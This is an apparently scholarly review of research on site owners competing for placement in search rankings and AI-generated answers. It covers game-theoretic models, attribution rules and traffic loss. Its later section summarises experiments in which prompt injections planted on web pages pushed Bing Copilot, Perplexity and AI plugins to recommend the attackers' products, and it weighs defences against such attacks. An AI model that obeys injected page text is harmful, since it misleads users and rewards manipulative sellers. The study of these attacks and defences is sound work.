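These models assume that an owner can tell which edits would help, given the rivals' current pages. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, consider owners who hire SEO experts and judge them in hindsight. An owner's regret is what the best single page would have earned over the period, minus what the owner earned. A learning method is "no-regret" if the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

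The result covers ranking rules that give each site a score g, which falls with distance from the query, and set its chance of coming first to its score divided by the sum of all sites' scores. If g is concave, meaning that it falls at a constant or increasing rate as distance grows, no-regret learning leads to an equilibrium. Two examples are the linear score b − distance and the square root of 1 − distance. The guarantee doesn't cover the softmax score, because it falls steeply at first and then levels off.

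The guarantee applies to each owner's average page over time, so a page that kept alternating between 0.2 and 0.6 would count as having converged to 0.4. In the simulations, the pages themselves also settled. The method assumes that owners learn after every round how a small change in any direction would have affected their payoff. That seems optimistic for conversational search, where owners can observe much less.

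In this model, one page can also compete for several information needs at once, and the owner's payoff depends on the page's average chance of coming first across them. In the simulations, users did worse as the number of needs grew while the number of owners stayed the same. Madmon and colleagues suggest that owners who can't satisfy most of the needs have less reason to move away from their original pages. Adding owners also left users worse off, because each owner had a smaller chance of coming first and so less reason to compete.

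*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence about what people do with much less information. In its experiment, 52 students competed for course credit over eight rounds by writing short texts for 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Each query had five competitors, except one that had six. The students saw the previous round's ranking and all the competing texts, but knew nothing about the features the ranking function used.

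Students who had lost made their texts more like the previous winner's. In texts that lost at least four times before winning, the proportion of query words, the share of common words and other features gradually moved toward the winners' levels, from above or below. Adding words that the last winner had used tended to help. A classifier given only the changes in the texts, without access to the ranking function, correctly predicted whether a losing text would win next in 87.8% of cases, compared with 75.3% for guessing that every one would lose again.

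Raifer and colleagues explain the copying with a repeated game in which each author knows only that the ranking score has a single peak somewhere along a line. If a text at 0.6 beats one at 0.3, the peak can't be below 0.3, so the loser should move up. With the ranking function unknown, the loser minimises regret by moving just far enough to reach the nearest possible peak, and the winner should stay put. Editing carries almost no penalty in this game, so authors have no reason to drop back, unlike the sites in the publishers' game.

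In the real competition, most students held first place in a match for at most three rounds in a row, and only two never won. Eight rounds are too few to show whether the students would eventually have settled.

The texts also became less relevant over the rounds, and the ranking became less effective, which Raifer and colleagues attribute partly to SEO. The design probably contributed too, because from the second round the ranking function rewarded texts for differing from the relevant example that every student had received at the start. Students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. Keyword stuffing declined until the fifth round, when the researchers raised the reward for first place and removed the credit for finishing near the bottom, and then it increased. The higher stakes may have encouraged manipulation, but there was no control group.

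*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) extends this work to authors who compete for several queries that express the same need. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* that competing authors again copied texts that had ranked highly.

### Rewarding pages for being different

If every site owner copies the top-ranked page, users get several versions of the same page. Search engines already have methods for diversifying results, and an earlier study found that these methods can reduce copying. Reinman and colleagues, who cite that study, ask whether the sites still reach an equilibrium when the search engine diversifies its results.

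In Reinman and colleagues' model, a query has several aspects, such as a tablet's price and its battery life, and each is a point in the same space as the pages. Every position in the list has some value to an owner, but lower positions are worth less. Owners lose nothing by editing their pages, and they know the ranking method. Reinman and colleagues analyse two existing methods. xQuAD favours pages that cover aspects higher-ranked pages don't cover, and xMMR favours pages that differ from those already ranked.

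xQuAD can fail at the one thing it is meant to do. If the aspects are spread symmetrically around their average, every owner does best to publish the average page, whatever the others do. With price at 0 and battery life at 1, equally popular, all the sites would publish the same page at 0.5, half about each. Uneven aspects can remove the equilibrium altogether, as in an example with three sites where 75% of users want one aspect and 25% want the other.

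With xMMR, a page identical to a higher-ranked one earns nothing, so the sites' pages must differ in any equilibrium. An equilibrium always exists with two sites but may not with three, even when users are evenly split between two aspects. Without an equilibrium, the sites could keep changing their pages indefinitely.

Reinman and colleagues propose ranking pages by the benefit each would add for the user, given the pages above it. The resulting game has at least one equilibrium if a page's benefit doesn't depend on the pages below it and would be greater if the page ranked higher. When the benefit rewards novelty, as in xMMR, there is always an equilibrium in which the pages differ. When it rewards coverage of a query's aspects, as in xQuAD, every site still ends up publishing the same page if the aspects are symmetric.

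This equilibrium may put newcomers at a disadvantage. The model breaks ties in a fixed order, which could reflect something like PageRank. The site that wins every tie publishes the page that is best on its own, the next site publishes the best complement to it, and so on down the list. Sites therefore rank in the tie-breaking order, and a newcomer that loses every tie ends up last, even though it could write any page the leader can.

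## Site owners competing for citations in a generated answer

In the ranked-list games, site owners compete to write the page closest to a query, which their pages can't change. A conversational search engine also writes an answer. If it cites the pages that best match its answer, site owners are competing to match a text that their own pages helped produce. Editing one page can then change the answer, and therefore how well every rival's page matches it.

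In *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) extend the publishers' game to site owners competing for citations in a generated answer. They ask when site owners would stop editing, and whether users are better off once they do.

### The generative publishers' game

As in the ranked-list version, pages and the user's question, x\*, are points in a space, and each of n owners publishes a page xᵢ but would prefer to publish an original page x₀ⁱ. The engine reads the k pages closest to the question and produces an answer, y, which is also a point:

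y = α · (average of the k closest pages) + (1 − α) · z

Here z stands for the language model's prior information about the question, and α sets how much weight the pages get. If α is 0 and z equals the question, the answer is the question itself, and the game becomes the ranked-list game.

An attribution function then gives owner i a share of the credit, rᵢ, which Dekel and colleagues interpret as the probability of coming first in the list of citations. The shares add up to 1. The owner's payoff is again this share minus a penalty for editing, λᵢ · d(xᵢ, x₀ⁱ), where d is the scaled squared distance.

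Dekel and colleagues compare three attribution functions. Winner-takes-all gives all the credit to the page closest to the answer and splits it equally if there is a tie. Softmax again makes each share proportional to e^(−β · distance), but the distance is now the one between the page and the answer. The linear function starts from equal shares and adjusts them:

rᵢ = 1/n + m · (average distance of the other pages from y − own distance from y)

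As before, the slope m can't exceed 1/n, since a steeper one could produce negative shares.

Owners and users have separate welfare measures. Owners' welfare is the sum of their payoffs, which equals 1 minus the total cost of editing. Users' welfare combines the relevance of the answer to the question, 1 − d(x\*, y), with the relevance of the cited pages to the answer. The second part does not depend on the question, so a page that perfectly supports a useless answer gets the maximum score on that part.

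### What one edit does to three sites

Suppose three sites review the same tablet, and each review covers only battery life and price. A page's position is the share of its text about battery life, which is 0.5 for site A, 0.7 for B and 0.9 for C. For simplicity, assume the engine reads all three pages and adds nothing of its own, so the answer's position is their average, 0.7. If A then moves to 0.8, the answer moves to 0.8 as well.

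| | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position before the edit** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Position after the edit** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Share under winner-takes-all** | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | |
| **Share under softmax, β = 1** | 0.329 → 0.336 | 0.342 → 0.332 | 0.329 → 0.332 | |
| **Share under the linear function, m = 1/3** | 0.327 → 0.337 | 0.347 → 0.332 | 0.327 → 0.332 | |

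B's page no longer matches the answer, even though B hasn't changed it. A's page matches exactly because A moved it to the midpoint between B's and C's pages, which is also the average of all three.

B can now do the same by moving to 0.85, then C can move to 0.825, and so on. Dekel and colleagues use this sequence to show that edits under winner-takes-all can continue forever. If each site's original page is at 0.5 and λ is 1, no edit carries a penalty above 0.13, while each raises the editor's share from 0 to 1. The pages become almost identical, all close to 0.83, but the credit keeps passing from one site to the next.

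This game has equilibria, but the sites never reach one this way. If all three had published the same page, a site that moved away would be further from the new average than the two that stayed, so it would lose its third of the credit. This holds wherever the three pages are on the line. The user's question doesn't affect the credit, because the engine reads every page and relies on nothing else. Three identical pages about price would therefore be an equilibrium even if the user had asked about battery life.

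### Which attribution rules let the sites settle

Some games under winner-takes-all have no pure equilibrium. Suppose the question is at 1 and the engine reads only the two pages closest to it. A's original page is also at 1, so A has no reason to move, while the original pages of B and C are at 0. The answer lies halfway between A's page and the other page the engine reads. These two pages are equally close to the answer, so each gets half the credit, and the third site gets nothing.

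B and C therefore keep increasing their effort to beat each other to second place, as sites do for first place in the ranked list. When the effort needed for second place is almost as great as the benefit, one of them gives up and restores its original page. The other then reduces its effort, and the competition starts again. This happens whenever λ is above 1/3. With a lower λ, all three sites can stay at 1 and share the credit.

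Softmax doesn't guarantee in general that the edits will end, either. Dekel and colleagues prove that it doesn't produce a potential game, in which a single function tracks every owner's gains and so improving edits must end. A game can still settle without a potential, so they also construct a cycle. A's original page is at 1, those of B and C are at 0, and the engine averages all three. In one version of this example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 6, the sites can repeat four edits forever, each of which benefits the site that makes it. A returns from 0.4 to 1, C moves from 0 to 0.4 to be nearer the middle, A joins C there, and C returns to 0, where it gets the same share for less effort.

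With β = 1, this cycle stops at the second edit, because moving to 0.4 would raise C's share by only 0.02 and carry a penalty of 0.10. With β = 6, the same move raises C's share by 0.21.

The linear function does guarantee that edits end, provided that the engine reads all n pages. The potential is

−(1 − α)m Σ d(xᵢ, z) − [αm(n − 2) / n(n − 1)] Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σ λᵢ d(xᵢ, x₀ⁱ)

where the middle sum runs over all pairs of pages. The three terms represent a pull towards what the model already knows, a pull towards the other pages, and a pull towards each owner's original page. The middle term works because the influence is mutual: when A moves closer to B, A gains exactly what B would gain by closing the same distance.

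If the engine reads only some of the pages, this symmetry is lost, because only the pages it reads can move the answer. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three sites, in which the question and all the original pages are at 0.5 and the engine reads the two closest pages.

| Edit | A | B | C | Answer | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
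| B moves right in three steps | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| C moves right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.227 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| A moves to the other end | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.293 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| B moves left | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| C moves left | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| A returns | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.340 | 0.340 |

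B's first edits move its page away from the answer, increasing the distance from 0 to 0.3. B still benefits because the edits move the answer even further from A's page, and the linear function rewards a site when its rivals match the answer badly. A then edits its page to get closer to the answer, and B and C move the answer away again.

The example proves that the guarantee fails, but it isn't a realistic picture of site owners. Editing carries almost no penalty (λ is 0.001), and A would do better to move to 0.5, where the engine would read its page. The engine never reads A's page during the cycle, yet A receives between 12% and 32% of the credit. This is a flaw in the model, since Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited only pages its search had retrieved. Giving unread pages no credit probably wouldn't make the game stable, though, because a tiny edit could then raise a page's credit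 from zero to a substantial share.

### Simulations with five sites

Dekel and colleagues then simulated the game with five sites in a two-dimensional space, running each setting 500 times. They drew the question and the original pages at random and set λ to 0.5. In each round, a randomly chosen site that could gain from an edit made the best edit from a fixed set. A run counted as settled if, within 1,000 rounds, it reached a point where no site could improve.

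When the engine read all five pages, every run settled under softmax and the linear function, and the softmax runs settled faster. Almost no runs settled under winner-takes-all. When the engine read fewer pages, runs under the two smoother rules settled less often. Dekel and colleagues suggest this is because reading fewer pages creates more points at which a small edit suddenly changes an owner's payoff.

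Under the smoother rules, giving the pages more weight in the answer led owners to edit less, made answers less relevant to the question, and made citations match the answers better. To see why, suppose three sites have original pages at 0, the question is at 1, and the model's own knowledge is exactly right, so z is also 1. The engine reads all three pages and uses the linear function with m = 1/3 and λ = 0.5.

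| Weight on the pages (α) | Where the sites settle | Answer | Relevance of the answer | Relevance of the citations | Sum of owners' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When α is 0, site owners have to move their pages towards a correct answer they can't influence. When α is 1, the answer is the average of their pages, so they have nothing to move towards and leave their pages unchanged. In that case the citations match the answer perfectly, but the answer is useless to the user.

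Winner-takes-all, the unstable rule, often served users better than the two smoother, stable rules. When the engine read all five pages and also used the model's own knowledge, winner-takes-all produced more relevant answers and citations than either of the others. This is probably because a small lead wins all the credit, so sites keep competing to get closer to the answer, while the model's knowledge keeps the answer close to the question. When the engine didn't use that knowledge (α = 1), answers were less relevant under winner-takes-all than under the smoother rules. Site owners' welfare was lowest under winner-takes-all.

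A platform's best choice therefore depends on whose welfare it values. Dekel and colleagues weighted the three welfare measures in every possible way and found the best rule for each weighting. Winner-takes-all did best when owners' welfare mattered little, softmax when it mattered most, and the linear function when the weights were more balanced. Reading more pages tended to be better for owners, and reading fewer for users.

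The simulations drew z from a distribution centred on the question, so on average the model's knowledge matched what the user needed. If that knowledge were out of date, the first term of the potential would pull pages towards the outdated answer. A tablet shop might then gain by repeating last year's price, and competition would make the engine's mistake harder to correct.

Softmax's good record is also due to very gentle competition. With β = 1, the closest page can receive at most 2.7 times the share of the furthest one, however badly the furthest page matches. In ChatGPT's retrieval lists, the top page was about 12 times as likely to be cited as a page at ranks 11 to 20. Rank isn't the same as distance from the answer, but this suggests that real engines distinguish between pages more sharply. Dekel and colleagues tested values of β only up to 2, so their simulations don't show whether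 five sites would settle under a steeper rule.

### Averaging and full information

Dekel and colleagues treat the generated answer as an average of its sources. A language model doesn't average its sources, but its real behaviour has no formula they could analyse. Their precedent is Rocchio's 1971 method, which improves a search by averaging documents already known to be relevant. Averaging works reasonably well for a question that combines several aspects, such as price and battery life, but poorly for contradictory facts. If one page lists a tablet's battery life as 7 hours and another as 11, the average is 9, which neither page supports. A language model would more likely pick one figure or report both.

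Averaging also favors the page in the middle, so the sites in these examples converge. In practice, an engine might cite a page for a measured battery life that no other page gives, even though the page resembles none of the others. The prediction that sites will converge therefore depends on the assumption that engines credit typical pages.

A page's closeness to the question or the answer matters to some extent. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages on the same website, each standard deviation increase in how closely a page's best paragraph matched users' questions came with 15.5% more citations. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, found that the pages with the most influence on an answer were closer to it in meaning. Their measure of influence includes the overlap in wording between page and answer, so this result partly follows from the measure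 itself.

Unlike in the game, two equally close pages don't always get equal credit. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) studied 113 pairs of pages that an AI agent had retrieved in the same search and that appeared to support the same fact. The researchers kept everything else in the agent's input fixed and rewrote one page either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received about 0.5 more citations per answer, although the test couldn't establish whether it was more likely to be cited at all. When they generated answers again from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

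The publisher and the brand can also affect which content a model favors. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests models on conflicting data from sources such as a civil registry and a social media user, and finds that they favor some kinds of source over others. Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model the same product description under different brand names. The model put it in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another, even though the prompt stated that the names were random.

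In the game, the model's knowledge influences only the answer, but in ChatGPT it also affects which pages the engine reads. The model included a brand in its search queries 67% of the time when it would have recommended that brand without searching, compared with 11% for other brands. A little-known tablet maker could therefore lose out on a citation before the engine compares any pages.

A citation doesn't prove that a page influenced the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may write a statement from memory and then attach a plausible source. In that case, the site owner gets credit for an answer the page didn't affect, and the feedback between page and answer that defines the game is missing.

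Owners in the game also know far more than real ones, since they know every rival's page and can calculate exactly how an edit would change their share. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, put 200 questions about running gear to OpenAI's search product. Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6% (4% to 8%). Sielinski works for IQRush, a company with a commercial interest in such measurements, but the width of the intervals shows how imprecise the estimates are. In the linear cycle above, each of B's first three edits raises its share by less than one percentage point, which an owner couldn't detect with a sample of this size.

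Dekel and colleagues leave open whether less-informed owners would make the game more stable. Owners who ignore gains they can't measure might stop editing sooner. But an owner who mistakes a chance fall in citations for a rival's success might edit a page that was doing well and start a new round of needless changes.

### When the answer takes the visits

For many sites, a citation is worth little unless someone follows the link. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, model owners who earn money from visits and decide how much to invest in their pages. An owner chooses an effort level x between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a user who examines the page's search result will click on it. The probability that a user examines the result at rank j is pⱼ. The owner's payoff is

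x · pⱼ − γ · g(x)

where γ reflects how expensive good content is for that owner, and the cost g(x) rises faster and faster with effort. The search engine ranks pages by effort. An AI Overview lowers the probability that users examine the results below it.

If a page's rank were fixed, with γ = 1 and a cost of x², the owner's best effort would be half of pⱼ. Wu and colleagues estimated that users examine the top result with probability 0.99 when there is no overview and 0.76 when there is an overview without citations. If the owner's effort stayed the same, adding such an overview would reduce visits by 24%. But the owner would also cut effort from 0.50 to 0.38, bringing the total loss to 42%. The overview would then have poorer pages to summarise and would itself get worse, because its quality in the model depends on the owners' average effort.

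When owners compete for rank, no pure equilibrium exists. If two owners tie, either can move ahead with slightly more effort, and a clear leader can save money by doing slightly less. Owners therefore vary their effort at random. Wu and colleagues prove that when all owners have the same costs, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which every owner randomises in the same way. They compare this to news outlets that have similar budgets but invest in different topics.

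The probabilities come from an experiment in which 50 people completed 24 search tasks on a simulated search engine.

| Probability of examining a result | No overview | Overview without citations | Overview citing four pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ordinary result | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Fifth ordinary result | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Sum over ten ordinary results | 4.66 | 3.10 | 2.18 |
| Sum over the four cited links | | | 1.64 |

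Citations restored some of the attention lost to the overview, but total attention, at 3.82, was still lower than without an overview. They also moved attention from the ordinary results to the four cited pages.

Wu and colleagues used these figures to calculate how the overview affects the search engine's profit, which they assume is proportional to the benefit to users. If site owners keep their effort the same, a good enough overview can raise profit. But once owners adjusted their effort, profit was lower than without an overview in every setting they tested, even though the overview cited its sources.

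They propose two remedies. One is to choose citations so that every page except the lowest-ranked one gets the same expected increase in attention. The other is to pay owners according to the quality of their pages. Under fairly mild conditions, when all owners have the same costs, the best payment rate is also the same for every rank except the last. In most settings, the two remedies together raised long-term profit above its level without an overview. They often failed when the engine earned little from each satisfied user, because the payments then brought in too little extra revenue. Paying for quality also requires measuring it, so *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) bases its rewards on verifiable content.

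The experiment probably overstates how much citations help. Participants had to answer a question after each task, which encouraged them to read carefully, and they examined the first cited link with an estimated probability of 0.73. In the browsing data of Chapekis and colleagues, real users clicked a cited source on only about 1% of pages with an overview. Examining a link isn't the same as clicking it, but the gap is so large that citations may do little to restore the owners' income, and payments would then have to restore most of it. Participants also saw the three versions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences between the versions.

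The evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to sites is stronger than the evidence that they benefit users. Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, report a field experiment with more than 1,000 users in which AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by about 39.8% without making users more satisfied. If that result holds generally, even the short-term gain in Wu and colleagues' model may be small. Neither study measured whether site owners invest less when they lose visits, so the long-term decline remains a prediction of the model.

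Chan (2026) argues in *AI and the Collapse of the www* that visits to websites both pay for content and help search engines judge which sources are good. An AI platform that gives too little weight to future content will send websites too few visitors, and site owners may then stop replacing information that is expensive to produce, even if all the content is truthful and the AI's answers are accurate. Ordinary search also gets worse when it has fewer visits to learn from, so more people turn to the AI. Payments to site owners would replace the lost income, but the engines would still need another way to judge sources, and Chan proposes audits.

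## Attack or refrain: the prisoner's dilemma among site owners

Before deciding how much to edit a page, a site owner must decide whether to manipulate the search engine at all. Researchers have described this choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can attack or refrain (game theorists usually say "defect" or "cooperate"). Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both attack than if both refrain.

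The two tablet review sites were already in a prisoner's dilemma under the gradual ranking rule, where both edited lightly and earned 3 instead of 5. The name comes from a story about two prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker used the story to make a game by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher easier to understand. Flood and Dresher had persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row in 1950.

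### Rival attackers on Bing and Perplexity

Nestaas and colleagues looked for the dilemma in commercial engines in 2024. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own domain, some with prompt injections. In one test they asked Bing Copilot to choose between invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without an injection and 59.4% of the time with one, compared with 57.9% for a real camera. The rates can add up to more than 100% because one answer may recommend several cameras.

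The published table labels the first two rates "before attack" and "after attack", but the rate for real cameras is identical in both columns, and the preprint by Nestaas and colleagues gives it only once. The test therefore seems to compare invented cameras with and without injections in the same answers. If so, it measures an attacker's advantage over a rival who refrains, rather than what an owner gains by starting to attack.

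In another experiment, closer to the dilemma, researchers asked Bing, and Perplexity running Claude 3 Opus, to recommend one of four invented products, and varied how many of the four pages carried an injection. They report that an owner who had refrained always had an incentive to attack, and that all four did worse when everyone attacked than when nobody did. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after reading several injections.

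The chart of these results is less clear than that. It prints a number at each step, which the caption doesn't define but which appears to be the change in an owner's recommendation rate on joining the attackers. On Bing, the first attacker gains nothing, the second gains 32 percentage points, the third gains 28 and the fourth loses 16. With Claude 3 Opus, the changes are −5, +17, −7 and −99. If this reading is right, the last owner would have done better not to attack, so the game isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma. There is better evidence that everyone loses when everyone attacks than that attacking always helps the attacker.

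Nestaas and colleagues ran a similar test with news plugins for AI assistants. A single attack made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its rivals. With GPT-4 Turbo, each plugin gained by attacking, but the assistant chose the attackers less often when several competed. Claude 3 Opus preferred a plugin that described itself as neutral. One attack could override this preference, but after several attacks Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. A competitor that does not attack can therefore benefit when others do.

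The search tests used artificial queries. The test pages ranked too low for an ordinary query to return them, so the researchers named the products in the query and told the engine to look for them on the lab's domain. This imitates the case where all the pages already rank well. It also ensures that the rival injections reach the model together, whereas an ordinary search might return one of them or none.

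The test with the laboratory's GitHub page didn't have this problem. Perplexity's default model repeated the planted sentence in all eight answers for which it had read the page. But the test had only one attacker, so it shows that injections can work in ordinary searches, not that rivals end up in a dilemma. When the researchers searched for popular topics with Bing Copilot, it read at least one page ranked below tenth in Bing's index in half of the searches, so several attackers could plausibly reach the model without ranking near the top.

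Microsoft changed Bing after the researchers reported these attacks, and a separate change in April 2024 to how Bing passed pages to its model meant the original code no longer reproduced the results. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, concludes that the experiments demonstrate interference between attackers after retrieval but don't establish an equilibrium on the open web. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) reports the same pattern with rewritten pages instead of injections. Unedited pages lost visibility when competitors rewrote theirs, and pages rewritten with a single strategy did worse at 80% adoption than unedited pages did when nobody rewrote.

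### Hu's repeated game

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, both players attack. But site owners compete for the same queries month after month, so an owner who attacks now may face retaliation later. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025, revised 2026), Hu asks when the threat of retaliation is enough to stop both sides from attacking.

In the basic model, two sellers offer interchangeable products and compete for a market worth 1 in each round. They decide at the same time whether to attack. An attack costs c whether or not it works, and it succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If no attack succeeds, the sellers split the market equally. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to β, because the answers have got worse and users trust them less.

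The table gives each seller's expected payoff per round, with examples for c = 0.05 and β = 0.4.

| Situation | Payoff | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks alone (T) | 1/2 + p/2 − c | 0.850 | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| Both refrain (R) | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Both attack (Q) | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.258 | 0.375 | 0.438 |
| Refrains alone (S) | (1 − p)/2 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.400 |

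Two equal attackers each get half of the market on average. Q is that half minus the cost of the attack and minus half of the value lost when both attacks succeed, which happens with probability p². All three examples are prisoner's dilemmas because T > R > Q > S.

Hu first assumes permanent retaliation, which game theorists call a grim trigger. Both sellers refrain until one attacks, and both attack in every round after that. The strength of this threat depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. If δ is 0.6, a seller values one unit of profit next round as much as 0.6 units now.

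A seller who always refrains earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R / (1 − δ). A seller who attacks earns T once and Q in every later round, for a total of T + δQ / (1 − δ). Refraining is at least as good if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δQ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δQ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − Q)

From the table, T − R is p/2 − c, and T − Q is p/2 + (1 − β)p²/2. Doubling both gives Hu's condition for restraint:

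δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

Sellers who meet this condition can sustain restraint, but they may still attack. If each expects the other to attack in every round, attacking is the best response, however patient they are. The condition also gives sellers who are already attacking each other no reason to stop.

### Why a partial defence can backfire

With c = 0.05 and β = 0.4, the threshold for δ is about 0.59 when attacks succeed 80% of the time, 0.62 at 50% and 0.45 at 20%. A defence that cuts the success rate from 80% to 50% therefore makes restraint slightly harder to sustain, but cutting the rate to 20% makes it easier.

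The next table shows why for a seller with δ = 0.6. For this seller, losing 1 in every later round is equivalent to losing 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.5 today.

| Success probability | Gain from attacking first | Loss in each later round | Value today of all later losses | Seller's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.350 | 0.242 | 0.363 | Refrain |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.188 | Attack |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.093 | Refrain |

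Cutting an attack's success rate from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the immediate gain by 43% and the later losses by 48%. The losses fall more because much of the damage occurs when both attacks succeed. At a success rate of 0.2, the cost of the attack cancels half of its gain, so attacking is no longer worthwhile.

In this example the effect is tiny, since the defence would lead only sellers with δ between 0.59 and 0.62 to start attacking. The effect is larger when attacks are cheap. With c = 0.01, the δ threshold rises from 0.66 to 0.74 and then 0.80 as the success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then 0.2.

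A higher threshold also doesn't necessarily increase harm. If sellers attack anyway, cutting the success rate from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the expected loss of market value from 38% to 15%. An engine's operators should worry about the perverse effect only if many of its site owners are near the threshold, and nobody has measured whether they are.

### Capping success and raising costs

Hu then lets an attacker choose how strong an attack to use, up to a cap that the engine's defences impose. When the cost is fixed, the total payoff from attacking peaks at

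p\* = (1 − δ) / (2δ(1 − β))

The seller with δ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 would choose an attack strength of 0.56, because a stronger attack wins more in the first round but makes the later fighting more destructive. If the engine lowers the cap from 1 to 0.6, the seller's choice doesn't change. Hu calls this a "futile defense region". The cap has to fall to about 0.38 before this seller prefers to refrain.

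Hu shows that if weak attacks cost almost nothing, some weak attack can be profitable however low the cap is. But the profit from these attacks also shrinks towards zero.

The futility result depends on both sellers using the same success probability, so that a seller who attacks mildly can rely on equally mild retaliation. But when stronger attacks cost no more, each seller earns more by using the strongest one available, whatever the other does. If both do so, lowering the cap on success probability from 1 to 0.56 is harmful rather than futile, because it makes attacking more attractive. Lowering it further makes attacking less attractive, and below 0.38 the seller refrains. Hu's warning about partial defences therefore still holds, but for a different reason.

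Raising the cost of attacks, by contrast, lowers the threshold whatever the success rate, because it reduces the payoff from attacking first and from every later round of fighting. In the example, raising c from 0.05 to 0.056 would deter the seller with δ = 0.6 at every value of p. If c reaches half of p, a site gains nothing from attacking even when nobody retaliates.

Hu suggests rate limits, changing audits and closer review of sites that repeatedly make suspicious edits. These measures have to keep creating new work for attackers. If a seller has to do the work only once, the threshold at p = 0.5 rises from 0.62 to 0.73, so a filter that an attacker has to get around once deters less than one that requires new work every month.

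### Estimating the parameters

Hu takes estimates of p from earlier experiments, including the near-certain success of direct injections in some tests by Nestaas and colleagues and the much lower success of injections on a third page. For StealthRank, Hu converts the target's average position into a value for p between 0.80 and 0.95. This conversion is doubtful because p is supposed to be the probability of winning the whole market. A product that rises to third place in a list of ten would score 0.78 even if every buyer chose the first-place product.

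The high estimates also look out of date, since hidden instructions almost never worked in the tests on 13 newer models, and StealthRank gained far less under *GEO-Bench*'s common protocol.

Hu bases the cost c on the roughly $15, $50 and $450 that Pfrommer and colleagues spent on using models from different providers. If the relevant queries bring in between $1,000 and $100,000 of gross profit per round, c is between 0.00015 and 0.45. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the lowest c gives a threshold of 0.77, while at the highest c attacking is never profitable. The range is too wide to predict what sellers will do. The dollar figures also cover whole experiments instead of single attacks, and they leave out staff time. Hu's calibration gives no estimate for β.

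The discount factor δ depends on the length of a round, which is the time a rival takes to respond. At an interest rate of 10% a year, profit five years from now is worth 62% of the same profit today. If the threshold is 0.62, any lasting business whose rival responds within five years would therefore refrain from attacking. If the rival responds in three months, δ would be about 0.98.

Taken literally, the model implies that most established sellers are patient enough to refrain from attacking. Yet 31 companies planted prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and the Chinese network sold promotional articles to many clients. Impatience probably isn't the main reason for these attacks, so the model's other premises are worth examining.

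### Testing the premises

Hu assumes that each seller learns at the end of every round whether the other attacked. Real owners see only rankings, citations and traffic, which vary by chance, and Hu acknowledges that this would make restraint harder. Suppose a seller attacks until a rival notices, and the rival has a one-in-ten chance of noticing in each round. At p = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.94. A patient enough seller would still refrain, because the punishment is permanent once it starts.

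False alarms are a bigger problem. If chance changes in the answers lead one seller to suspect an attack in 5% of rounds, permanent retaliation will begin after 20 rounds on average, even if neither seller has attacked. Waiting for stronger evidence would reduce false alarms but give real attackers more time.

The threat of retaliation must also be credible. In Hu's dilemma, a seller whose rival attacks forever does best to attack too, so neither has a reason to stop alone. But both would gain by agreeing to stop, and a seller who expects such an agreement has less to fear from attacking first. An established brand may also decide against retaliating with hidden instructions because Google could penalise its site.

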